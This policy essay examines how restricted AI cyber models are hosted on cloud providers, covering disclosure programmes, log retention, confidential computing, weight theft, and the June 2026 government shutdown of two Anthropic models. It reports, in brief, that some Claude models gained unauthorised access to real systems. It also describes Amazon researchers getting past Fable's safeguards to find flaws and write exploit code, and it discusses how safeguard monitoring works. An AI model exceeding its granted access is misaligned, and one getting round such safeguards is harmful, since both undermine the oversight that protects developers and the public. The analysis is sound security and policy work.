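The developers of Xen, an open-source hypervisor, had to decide how to treat small providers several years earlier. AWS and many smaller hosting companies ran their customers' virtual machines on Xen. When the developers learned of a serious flaw, they sent the details and a patch to a "predisclosure list", usually about two weeks before making them public.

In 2012 the project publicly debated which cloud operators should be on this list. Some argued that large operators should get priority because warning them protected the most people. Others objected that this would give customers a security reason to leave small hosts for large ones, so a volunteer project would be helping big companies win business. A list open to everyone was also a problem, because an attacker could join it.

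The Xen project settled on criteria that did not depend on a hosting company's size. Any genuine public hosting provider that used Xen could apply to join the early-access list, as could software vendors and large organisations that ran Xen for themselves. The project published the criteria and the members' names, so a small host could see why a competitor was on the list and how to join it.

The list had a serious test in 2014, when the project learned of a flaw that could let one virtual machine read data belonging to others on the same computer. Before the project published the flaw on 1 October, AWS restarted up to about a tenth of its virtual machines and Rackspace restarted many of its own. The restarts protected their customers before attackers had the details, but also led people to guess within days that something was wrong with Xen.

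Operators outside the list could reasonably complain that members had used the embargo to protect their own customers while everyone else waited. Members were unsure what the rules allowed. The project consulted its users again, and its advisories now state whether members may install a fix before publication.

Xen was fairer than the chip makers because it chose members by published criteria. But it had to admit more members, which raised the risk that someone would leak the flaw. A similar rule for restricted models would be harder to run, because an advisory covers one flaw for two weeks, while access to Mythos lets a member look for new flaws in anybody's software.

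### The model or only its findings

Members of Xen's list got a description of the flaw and a patch, and they needed no special tool to protect their customers. Cloud providers might likewise not need Mythos if someone else used it and told them about the flaws they found.

Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse for security flaws found by AI, and the White House launched it in July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes the intended process, in which companies and researchers submit flaws through a platform that the government built with Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers from government and industry then remove duplicates, confirm which flaws are real, decide which matter most and help to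 fix them. Officials said they would also use Mythos and other restricted models to search for flaws.

How well shared findings could meet a provider's needs depends on the code. For open-source software, they are mostly enough. AWS repaired Firecracker after Anthropic reported the flaw, and it would have made little difference if the report had come through Gold Eagle. Sharing findings could also be fairer, because a small host and AWS could get the same warning on the same day.

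Sharing findings is harder for private code, because somebody has to run the model on the code first. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers searches of closed-source software only where Anthropic has permission. AWS could give that permission, or let Gold Eagle's engineers search its hypervisor, but either would mean showing the code to outsiders.

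Access to the model also helps after a flaw is found. An engineer who has just written a patch can ask the model whether it fully fixes the flaw and whether the same mistake appears elsewhere. A provider that receives only the findings must send the patch back and wait for an answer, or use a public model. This is a nuisance in a quiet month, but it could delay the response by days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

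The case for giving providers the model itself is strongest for their private code and for urgent repairs. For everything else, a good warning system could provide most of the protection, and it would reach far more companies.

It isn't yet clear whether Gold Eagle will be such a system. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists details missing from the announcement, including who takes part, how the programme chooses software to test, and how long participants have findings before others do. It is also unclear whether a software company may warn its customers about a flaw it learns of through the programme, or whether anyone promises to install the fixes. If the government shared findings only with a few large companies, it would repeat the dispute over Spectre and Meltdown, with a different organisation in charge.

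A clearinghouse would be an attractive target too, since it would hold a list of unfixed flaws. In July officials were still building a way to distribute findings without leaking them. They also said the effort depended on a 2015 law on sharing security information, which was due to expire in September, and that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law was not renewed.

The same executive order invites developers to give the government their models up to 30 days before release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Insurance Journal that this early access isn't "directly actionable" the way an ordinary flaw report is. An engineer can learn from a report what to repair, but someone with a model still has to point it at the right code, check what it finds and write the fix. A cloud provider with early access would have to do the same work.

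### The data that would settle it

The providers already hold most of the evidence. For each serious flaw that AWS, Google or Microsoft found with a restricted model in a shared layer, the useful facts are:

- the date the provider confirmed the flaw, and the date it finished repairing every affected machine
- whether the flaw would have let an attacker reach other customers' data
- whether customers had to install anything, and how many had done so after 7, 30 and 90 days
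- whether a public model finds the same flaw when given the same code and budget
- when someone outside the provider found the flaw independently, if anyone did

The providers could publish these as totals after fixing the flaws, without describing any individual flaw. Pesoli and colleagues recommend that reports on AI searches also include the number of rejected findings and the hours people spent checking them. Those figures would show whether fixing flaws is the bottleneck inside a cloud company.

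The comparison with a public model matters most for judging restricted access. For a fair comparison, a provider would run both models on the same old version of its code, and the engineers using each model would not know what the other had found. Suppose Mythos found 30 flaws that could expose other customers' data, the public model found 5 of them, and the provider repaired all 30 within a week, months before any outsider discovered one. That would be excellent evidence that early access protects customers. If the public model found 28, or if customers had still not installed most of the repairs three months later, the provider's early access would have done little to protect them.

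## Whether a restricted model is secure with a cloud provider

A developer that puts its model on a cloud provider's servers can lose control of it if someone steals the weights or uses the model without permission. Theft is the main reason to worry about hosting. Whoever copies the weights can run the model anywhere without its outer safeguards, and the developer can never get it back. Unauthorized use is far less serious because the developer can cut off the intruders once it finds out. In the reported breach of Mythos Preview, the intruders only used the model.

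### What happens to a request

Suppose a bank has Anthropic's approval to use Mythos and wants to examine its payment software with it. The bank needs that approval whichever cloud it uses, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same policies on every platform that offers the model.

Each time one of the bank's engineers sends a request, the cloud provider checks who is asking. On Microsoft Foundry, Mythos users must sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Other Claude models there also accept an API key, a long password that works for anyone who has it. Requiring a sign-in is safer, but it means Anthropic relies on Microsoft to tell an approved engineer from an impostor.

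The request then travels, encrypted, to a machine that holds the weights. AWS runs those machines for Bedrock, and Google runs them for the standard version of Claude on Google Cloud. But according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Mythos and Fable run only on Anthropic's infrastructure when customers use them through Foundry, so Microsoft checks identities and handles billing but doesn't operate the models.

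Some safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs called classifiers, which scan prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Amy Herzog explains in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that when a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos users are allowed to do much of what Fable blocks, so catching misuse of Mythos depends more on monitoring.

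The bank's administrators can remove an engineer's access, the provider can suspend the bank's account, and Anthropic can withdraw its approval. But the provider has to carry out Anthropic's decision on a service Anthropic doesn't run. During the June shutdown, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access on Bedrock, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

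| Service | Who runs the model | Who keeps prompts and answers | What Anthropic receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days | No prompts or answers |
| Google Cloud (Google-managed) | Google | Google, for up to 30 days | Shared data from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Microsoft Foundry (Mythos and Fable) | Anthropic | Anthropic, normally for 30 days | All of it, though staff normally read only flagged content |

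### Who keeps the logs

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of variations of a refused prompt, hoping that one works, or spread an operation over several accounts. For this reason, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of logs for Mythos-class models since 9 June 2026, even from customers whose previous agreements ruled out storing their data. A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers can open flagged conversations on systems Anthropic runs, and they can't alter the record of what they opened.

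Logs can also reveal a model that misbehaves without anyone telling it to. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* refers to three incidents Anthropic reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Customers disliked the first version of the rule. Anyone who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, whereas with every earlier model this data had stayed with AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that Bedrock was no longer a neutral broker. Techzine reported that Microsoft sold Fable 5 to its customers but kept it out of its own employees' model catalogue while it studied the retention rules.

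AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock no longer shares any content with developers. AWS keeps the prompts and answers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its own staff do any human review. Those terms name only the Fable models, but Anthropic's policy, which also covers Mythos, keeps retained data in AWS too.

This protects the customer's privacy better but weakens the developer's oversight. If a thief used a bank employee's login to run Mythos on Bedrock, Anthropic would depend on AWS to notice and report what it found. The arrangement is weakest when AWS is the customer, because AWS would then be reviewing its own engineers. It also appears to conflict with the rules of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which treat Bedrock as unable to supply the human review that the programme requires. That review may have to be done by Anthropic's own reviewers, or one of the two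 documents may be out of date.

Google's terms give the developer a larger role. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google logs every prompt and answer for all versions of Mythos and Fable, and for OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Google and the developers both run automated tools over the logs, and Google employees may read flagged prompts. Customers can't encrypt these logs with their own keys. Customers who use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 must also share the data with Anthropic, but under Anthropic's policy, data retained through Google stays in Google Cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the data inside Google Cloud, but customers such as banks would want to know whether they do.

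Google monitors its own restricted model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), less closely than it monitors a competitor's model on the same platform. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review of their Argon logs, which stay inside the customer's environment. The difference is probably due more to competitors' demands than to any difference in danger, but it means a host's monitoring can vary with whose model it is.

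OpenAI asks AWS to keep less traffic on Bedrock than Anthropic does. For nearly all of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS would therefore have little to examine after a slow attack made up of harmless-looking requests.

Anthropic's next step is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September, which lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse and send alerts to the customer. Help Net Security notes that the customer must provide the staff to investigate them. This works well against stolen logins, because the customer wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does, but it works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model.

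Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models on Bedrock without log retention, through 31 December 2026. Some of the largest companies are therefore monitored less than ordinary customers. Anthropic shouldn't extend that exemption to Mythos, because its permitted uses include building exploits.

### Services the developer runs itself

Customers can also buy Claude through a cloud account while Anthropic runs the model. With Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles sign-in and billing. Anthropic processes the prompts outside AWS's control, and the data may leave AWS. *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a similar service on Google Cloud on 22 October. Foundry's version of Mythos works much the same way.

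For a restricted model, developer-run services have clear advantages. Anthropic can look for misuse across all its customers on these services at once, and can cut off a customer without asking anyone. New features usually arrive there on the same day as on Anthropic's own service, while Bedrock has its own release schedule. If an improved safeguard requires changes to the software around the model, Bedrock customers may have to wait for the safeguard too.

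The main drawback is that some defenders can't use them. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need certain US government security approvals or need AWS to be the only company processing their data. Customers can also be strict about the Azure-hosted versions of other Claude models. InfoQ (2026) reported a consultant's statement that a large Dutch bank had banned Anthropic's models on Foundry. The statement came in a discussion of Anthropic's role as data processor and the possible transfer of flagged content to its reviewers. Anthropic now stores flagged content on Azure, but its staff can still review it.

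OpenAI has relied on a cloud provider even for a very small release. When it previewed GPT-5.6 to selected partners and gave their names to the US government, about 20 of them used the model through Amazon Bedrock, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. By late October, neither OpenAI nor Google had said who ran the software day to day for OpenAI's newer models on Google Cloud. Customers need that information to determine who could read their prompts.

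### Confidential computing and attestation

A provider can encrypt a model's weights when they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine might then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts part of its memory and blocks the machine's operator from reading it, even through the hypervisor.

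The developer also needs to know what software is running in that protected area. This is what attestation is for:

1. The developer approves a version of the software and records its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The provider loads the software, and the hardware takes its own fingerprint.
3. A secret key inside the chip signs this fingerprint, and the provider sends the result to the developer.
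4. If the signature is genuine and the two fingerprints match, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights.

If someone at the provider added a line of code that copied the weights to another machine, the fingerprints would differ and the developer would withhold the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which the company operating the machines manages the hardware and networks but never sees the unencrypted weights, the keys or the decrypted memory.

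AWS claims something close to this for Mantle, the system behind newer Bedrock models. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* lists a Mantle address for the model. In AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the engineer Anthony Liguori writes that no AWS employee can sign in to the machines, that AWS installs only signed software, and that attestation covers the services handling weights. AWS calls this "zero operator access", a phrase that applies to the running machines, and makes an exception for the stored prompts that its staff may review.

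The security firm NCC Group examined Nitro, the hardware and software underneath AWS's virtual machines, and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims about staff access. That review took place in 2023, two years before Mantle, according to a timeline in slides by AWS (2026). AWS also says in the slides that it has mathematically verified how a new component isolates virtual machines. Such a proof is strong evidence about the component, but it doesn't cover everything around it.

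It also matters who checks the attestation. If AWS checks its own machines, a dishonest engineer would find it very hard to install altered software, but AWS as a company could still approve a different version. If Anthropic checks them and holds the decryption key, AWS can't do that alone. Liguori's post doesn't specify which arrangement applies to the weights. For a developer whose host is also a rival, this is probably the most important question about the system.

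Other vendors make similar promises. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, announced in October 2026 that customers could keep their own encryption keys, approve each visit by its support staff and use attestation to verify machines. It also promised not to train its own models on customers' data. CoreWeave made these claims in a press release, which said that it "intends" to offer the part that would protect weights during use, starting with selected machines. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google also planned to add confidential computing for OpenAI's models but had launched the preview without it.

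Chutes, a company that sells confidential computing, warned that some finished systems attest only the main processor. The graphics chips that run the model, and the weights in their memory, can then be outside the protected area even though the customer receives a valid certificate.

Physical attacks are harder to deal with. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to defeat protections in recent Intel and AMD processors and produce false attestations, including for systems that used Nvidia's chips. The processor makers generally don't claim that these protections stop physical attacks. That is reasonable for most customers, who mainly fear remote hackers, but it is a serious limit when the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers, might steal the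 model.

Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved software is sound or whether the person using it is honest. An impostor with a working login would get answers from an attested copy of Mythos.

### Excluding a company that owns the servers

A developer can't easily keep a restricted model away from a cloud provider whose machines it already rents. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all supply infrastructure for every Anthropic product, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' legal documents. "Anthropic infrastructure" in the Foundry documentation may therefore mean servers that Anthropic rents from one of the three, so a customer who buys Mythos from Microsoft could be using a model that runs on Amazon's machines.

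Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took this argument further in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025). Habryka argued that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the computing provider that hosts them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which Habryka took to include teams at the companies that host its weights. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop those teams and concluded that it was probably breaking its own safety policy.

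The dispute is partly about what Anthropic's policy meant. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it promised to resist, and people disagreed about whether that exclusion covered a cloud company's executives. People also disagree about how well a cloud can protect a model. Defenders of the providers argue that a well-built cloud stops any single employee, even one standing next to the server, from reaching customers' data, and the NCC Group review supports this. Habryka thinks a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could still extract the weights. TEE.fail makes that more believable, although such a team would need the cloud company's cooperation or have to work unnoticed in a guarded building.

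A cloud provider is also unlikely to steal a customer's model deliberately, because it would risk a great deal by doing so. If Amazon were caught copying Anthropic's weights, every other company with valuable data on AWS would have reason to leave, and Amazon would damage its investment in Anthropic. These commercial risks do much less to deter a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one of the provider's engineers.

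Excluding a cloud provider still has some practical effect, but the effect depends on the provider's role. Anthropic can refuse to let AWS's engineers prompt Mythos even while the model runs on AWS hardware. It can also run the model's software itself, which gives AWS's staff fewer reasons to touch the system. But AWS keeps physical control of the hardware unless Anthropic moves the model out of AWS's buildings. Taking Mythos off Bedrock while still running it on rented AWS servers would therefore only partly protect the weights from AWS.

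Adding a new host does increase the risk. Suppose the chance of theft in a year is 2% on the servers a developer already uses and 1% at a new provider. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98%

Suppose the existing servers carry a 2% security risk and the new provider carries a 1% risk. These figures are invented, since nobody has published a reliable estimate of either risk. Using both is riskier than using either alone, even though the new provider is safer than the existing servers. But if the developer already keeps the weights in the new provider's data centres, the 2% already includes much of the 1%. A managed service there would mainly add the risk from extra machines and the staff who run them.

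### Breaches, leaks and outages

The most serious case for judging how well a provider protects what it holds is a 2023 breach at Microsoft. In May and June, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They had obtained a digital key that let them pass as users who had already logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. At the time of the board's report, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. The State Department had detected the intrusion, partly because it paid extra for detailed logs.

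Mythos on Foundry also relies on Microsoft to confirm who has logged in. A similar failure could let an attacker pose as an approved bank and use the model, though Anthropic's monitoring might catch the unusual activity. That failure alone wouldn't give the attacker the weights. The report is evidence about Microsoft, not cloud providers in general, because the Board found that other large providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

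Microsoft has since moved the signing of consumer logins into confidential virtual machines and made security part of employees' performance reviews. There is little independent evidence of how well these changes have worked. The Board was the most authoritative source of such evidence until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

In the second Microsoft case, information about software flaws may have leaked. Microsoft tells selected security companies about some flaws shortly before it publishes the fixes, so they can prepare protections for their customers. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, around the time the first fixes came out. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member of the advance-notice programme had leaked the details. In August, Microsoft stopped giving some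 Chinese companies sample exploit code.

The timing was suspicious, but it doesn't prove a leak. Researchers had already demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a public contest in May, and the first patches were incomplete, so attackers could have worked from those instead. The case is weak evidence of how well Microsoft guards a model. It is more relevant to the security of a model's findings, since a provider that uses Mythos will accumulate details of unrepaired flaws and may need to share some of them with partners.

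Also in July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the commands for them, but often lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful one. Within days, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work. ProPublica did not report any wrongdoing by the engineers.

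The Microsoft case is the more useful of the two for anyone writing a hosting contract. Microsoft had a rule about who could touch sensitive systems and people to enforce it, but the rule depended on supervisors who couldn't understand the work they were supervising. A developer should therefore ask which employees and contractors can change the software around its weights, which countries they work in, and who is competent to check the changes. A system that lets nobody log in, as AWS claims for Mantle, avoids part of the problem, but someone still writes and approves its updates.

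On 20 October 2025, a fault in an automated system at AWS disrupted a database service in Northern Virginia and then other services, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage shows that defenders could lose access to a model when they need it. A bank that ran its systems on AWS and reached Mythos only through Bedrock might lose its systems and the model at the same time. Nobody stole anything, so the outage is not evidence that AWS would fail to protect a model's weights from theft.

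The bank could avoid this by keeping a second route to the model. Anthropic notes that customers can switch between Bedrock and its own service on AWS, which has separate capacity, though a second route on another cloud would protect better against a widespread AWS failure. This is an argument for having more than one host, which conflicts with the aim of keeping few copies of the weights.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

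A restricted model has already reached people who weren't supposed to have it. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web reported that they showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. They had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

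Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the problem had spread beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group also used information from an earlier leak at another company. Anthropic has not published a fuller account of what went wrong.

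The reports don't blame AWS, Google or Microsoft, and they describe people using the model, not copying it. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against the developer's control of its suppliers than against cloud hosting. It also weakens the idea that keeping a model away from cloud companies makes it safe, since the weak point was a much less prominent company with legitimate access.

The group also had access for a worryingly long time. It used the model for two weeks and, according to Bloomberg, still had access when the story came out. Only about 50 organisations were supposed to have access then, so Anthropic had relatively few accounts to watch. Two months later, Anthropic introduced its 30-day logging rule to reveal patterns across many requests. The rule might not have caught this group, because curious people asking harmless questions look much like ordinary users. Checking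 who was using each account would probably have been more useful than checking what they asked.

### RAND's security levels and the alternatives

The research organisation RAND published the most widely used yardstick for protecting weights in May 2024, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

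| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, corporate spies and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND thought that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its first recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and using confidential computing. Offering Mythos on several clouds makes it harder to keep the weights on a small number of systems.

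The levels are out of date in one important respect, because RAND described attackers before models like Mythos could find serious flaws cheaply. A criminal gang with such a model might now carry out attacks that used to need a state's budget, so defences that reached SL3 in 2024 could fall short of it today even if nobody has weakened them. RAND published a shorter playbook later in 2024, and a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has since worked on designs for the highest level, but neither changed the basic definitions.

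The levels also measure only protection against theft of the weights. The intruders who used Mythos Preview did not need the weights, so a developer could reach SL5 and still have the same kind of incident.

None of the three large providers has published an independent RAND rating for the machines that hold Mythos. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could protect against opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced experts, which corresponds to about SL2. AWS may now rate higher because of its later work on Mantle, at least for protection against its own staff. The hackers who read Microsoft customers' email were the kind of attacker that SL4 is meant to stop. Large providers can probably resist most criminals but might fail against a determined state.

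Using only data centres built for the developer would keep rival companies away from the hardware, but it is not obviously more secure. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for such sites with the cloud company Fluidstack in November 2025. New sites take years to build, and the developer would have to match cloud providers' decades of experience in guarding buildings, vetting staff and checking equipment. Developers also make security mistakes, as when a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic revealed Mythos before launch.

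A specialised AI cloud such as CoreWeave has a different advantage: it says it doesn't compete with the developers it serves. That removes one motive for copying a model, but it doesn't stop a foreign spy. In October, its newest protections for weights were still only planned. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that a deployment is only as secure as its least secure chip and data centre. Adding a smaller host to please customers could therefore weaken the protection of an otherwise well-guarded model.

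Government data centres can offer cleared staff and better defence against spies. They would suit a model that only a few agencies use, but would be a poor way to serve hospitals or foreign power companies. Even the US military buys much of its computing from the large cloud providers.

The developer could also keep restricted models on as few existing systems as possible and let approved customers reach them from any cloud, as Anthropic does on Foundry. This looks like the best default because it adds no new operator, follows RAND's advice to limit copies, and lets the company that approves users keep the logs and the ability to shut off access. The provider can still defend its own code by sending requests to the model to search it for vulnerabilities. Provider-run hosting would then need a specific justification, such as a government team that can legally work only in AWS GovCloud. In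 such cases, the developer should hold the decryption keys and check the attestation itself.

Any of these arrangements should include a limit on how fast data can leave the machines. Such a limit is inexpensive, and it makes theft slow because weights are enormous compared with the text a model writes. Copying one terabyte of weights would take under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than eleven days at 1 megabyte a second. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. They give security staff time to notice a remote thief, but a provider that runs the machines has to enforce them, and they don't stop someone who can carry away a disk and its key.

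## Conflicting interests: Amazon, Anthropic and the shutdown of June 2026

A cloud provider could keep a developer's model perfectly secure and still, for commercial reasons, harm the developer or mislead officials and customers. The best test case so far came in June 2026, when a warning from Amazon prompted a US government order that took two Anthropic models offline. Amazon's conduct is hard to interpret because it was one of Anthropic's largest investors, a major supplier of its computing power and a competitor.

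### Investments and rival models

Anthropic reported in a November 2026 filing that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the stock-market listing, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). At the planned share price, Amazon's stake was worth between $135 billion and $150 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted them all into shares, but it has kept a cap on its ownership that prevents this for now.

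Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may add up to $20 billion. Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion more in April, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025. At about that time, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that share. Amazon also agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

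| Company | Money in Anthropic | Money in OpenAI | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%, plus convertible notes | Up to $50 billion agreed | Nova |
| Google | 13.7% | – | Gemini |
| Microsoft | $5 billion committed | 27% in late 2025 | MAI |

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can overrule Anthropic's founders. They have more influence as suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than three times the total Amazon has invested or promised to invest in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that the big cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power.

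Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined such ties in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published in January 2025. They used legal orders to obtain information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. For their investments, the cloud companies had received equity or revenue-sharing rights, and some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud.

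The FTC staff thought such deals could make it harder for other companies to get chips and engineers, and expensive for a developer to switch cloud providers. They also thought an investor could gain sensitive technical and business information that its competitors lacked. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The concern about information is the most relevant to the events of June, although in that case the information went to the government.

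### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. As with the later 5.2 versions, Fable was open to everyone, while Mythos went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Within two days, Amazon researchers got Fable to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from finding, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

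*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's, were a concern. The account of these calls comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to present the company well.

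On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both offline for everyone.

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry had to wait, though Anthropic promised to reconnect them as quickly as possible.

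### What each side said

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises a 13 June post in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that kept the abilities of Mythos out of a consumer product. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

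Anthropic objected that Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws shown in the demonstration as minor and already known. The company suspected that no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

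These two versions conflict less than they seem to. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But declining to withdraw a product is different from declining to repair it, and Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes.

Amazon told reporters that governments often consult large cloud providers about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. It did not confirm that its researchers had tested Fable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

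More than 125 outside security experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the White House to lift the controls, according to *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026). They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. The signatories included Bruce Schneier, who was publicly criticising Anthropic's Glasswing figures that same month, so support for the letter was not limited to the company's admirers.

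### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If so, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that an attacker couldn't already get from other models.

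One party to the dispute ran this test, and it chose the comparison models while its best product was off the market. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed the report after Anthropic shared it, provides some support. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had worked with published flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and that the report discussed no new flaws in real code. Moussouris, who also signed the open letter, considered the government's response an overreaction.

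Anthropic's argument still has a gap. Testing with known and planted flaws is sensible because the researchers can check the answers, but if those flaws are easy to find, the tests can't show how much the bypass allows. A more decisive test would have used a flaw that no weaker model could find. Sacks would have been right to worry if Fable had found it with the bypass, and the bypass would have proved minor if the remaining safeguards had stopped Fable.

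Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so its agreement would be important evidence. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and a statement from CAISI with its own test results would be much better evidence. When Lutnick commented publicly on lifting the controls, he referred to Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is too vague to confirm Anthropic's account.

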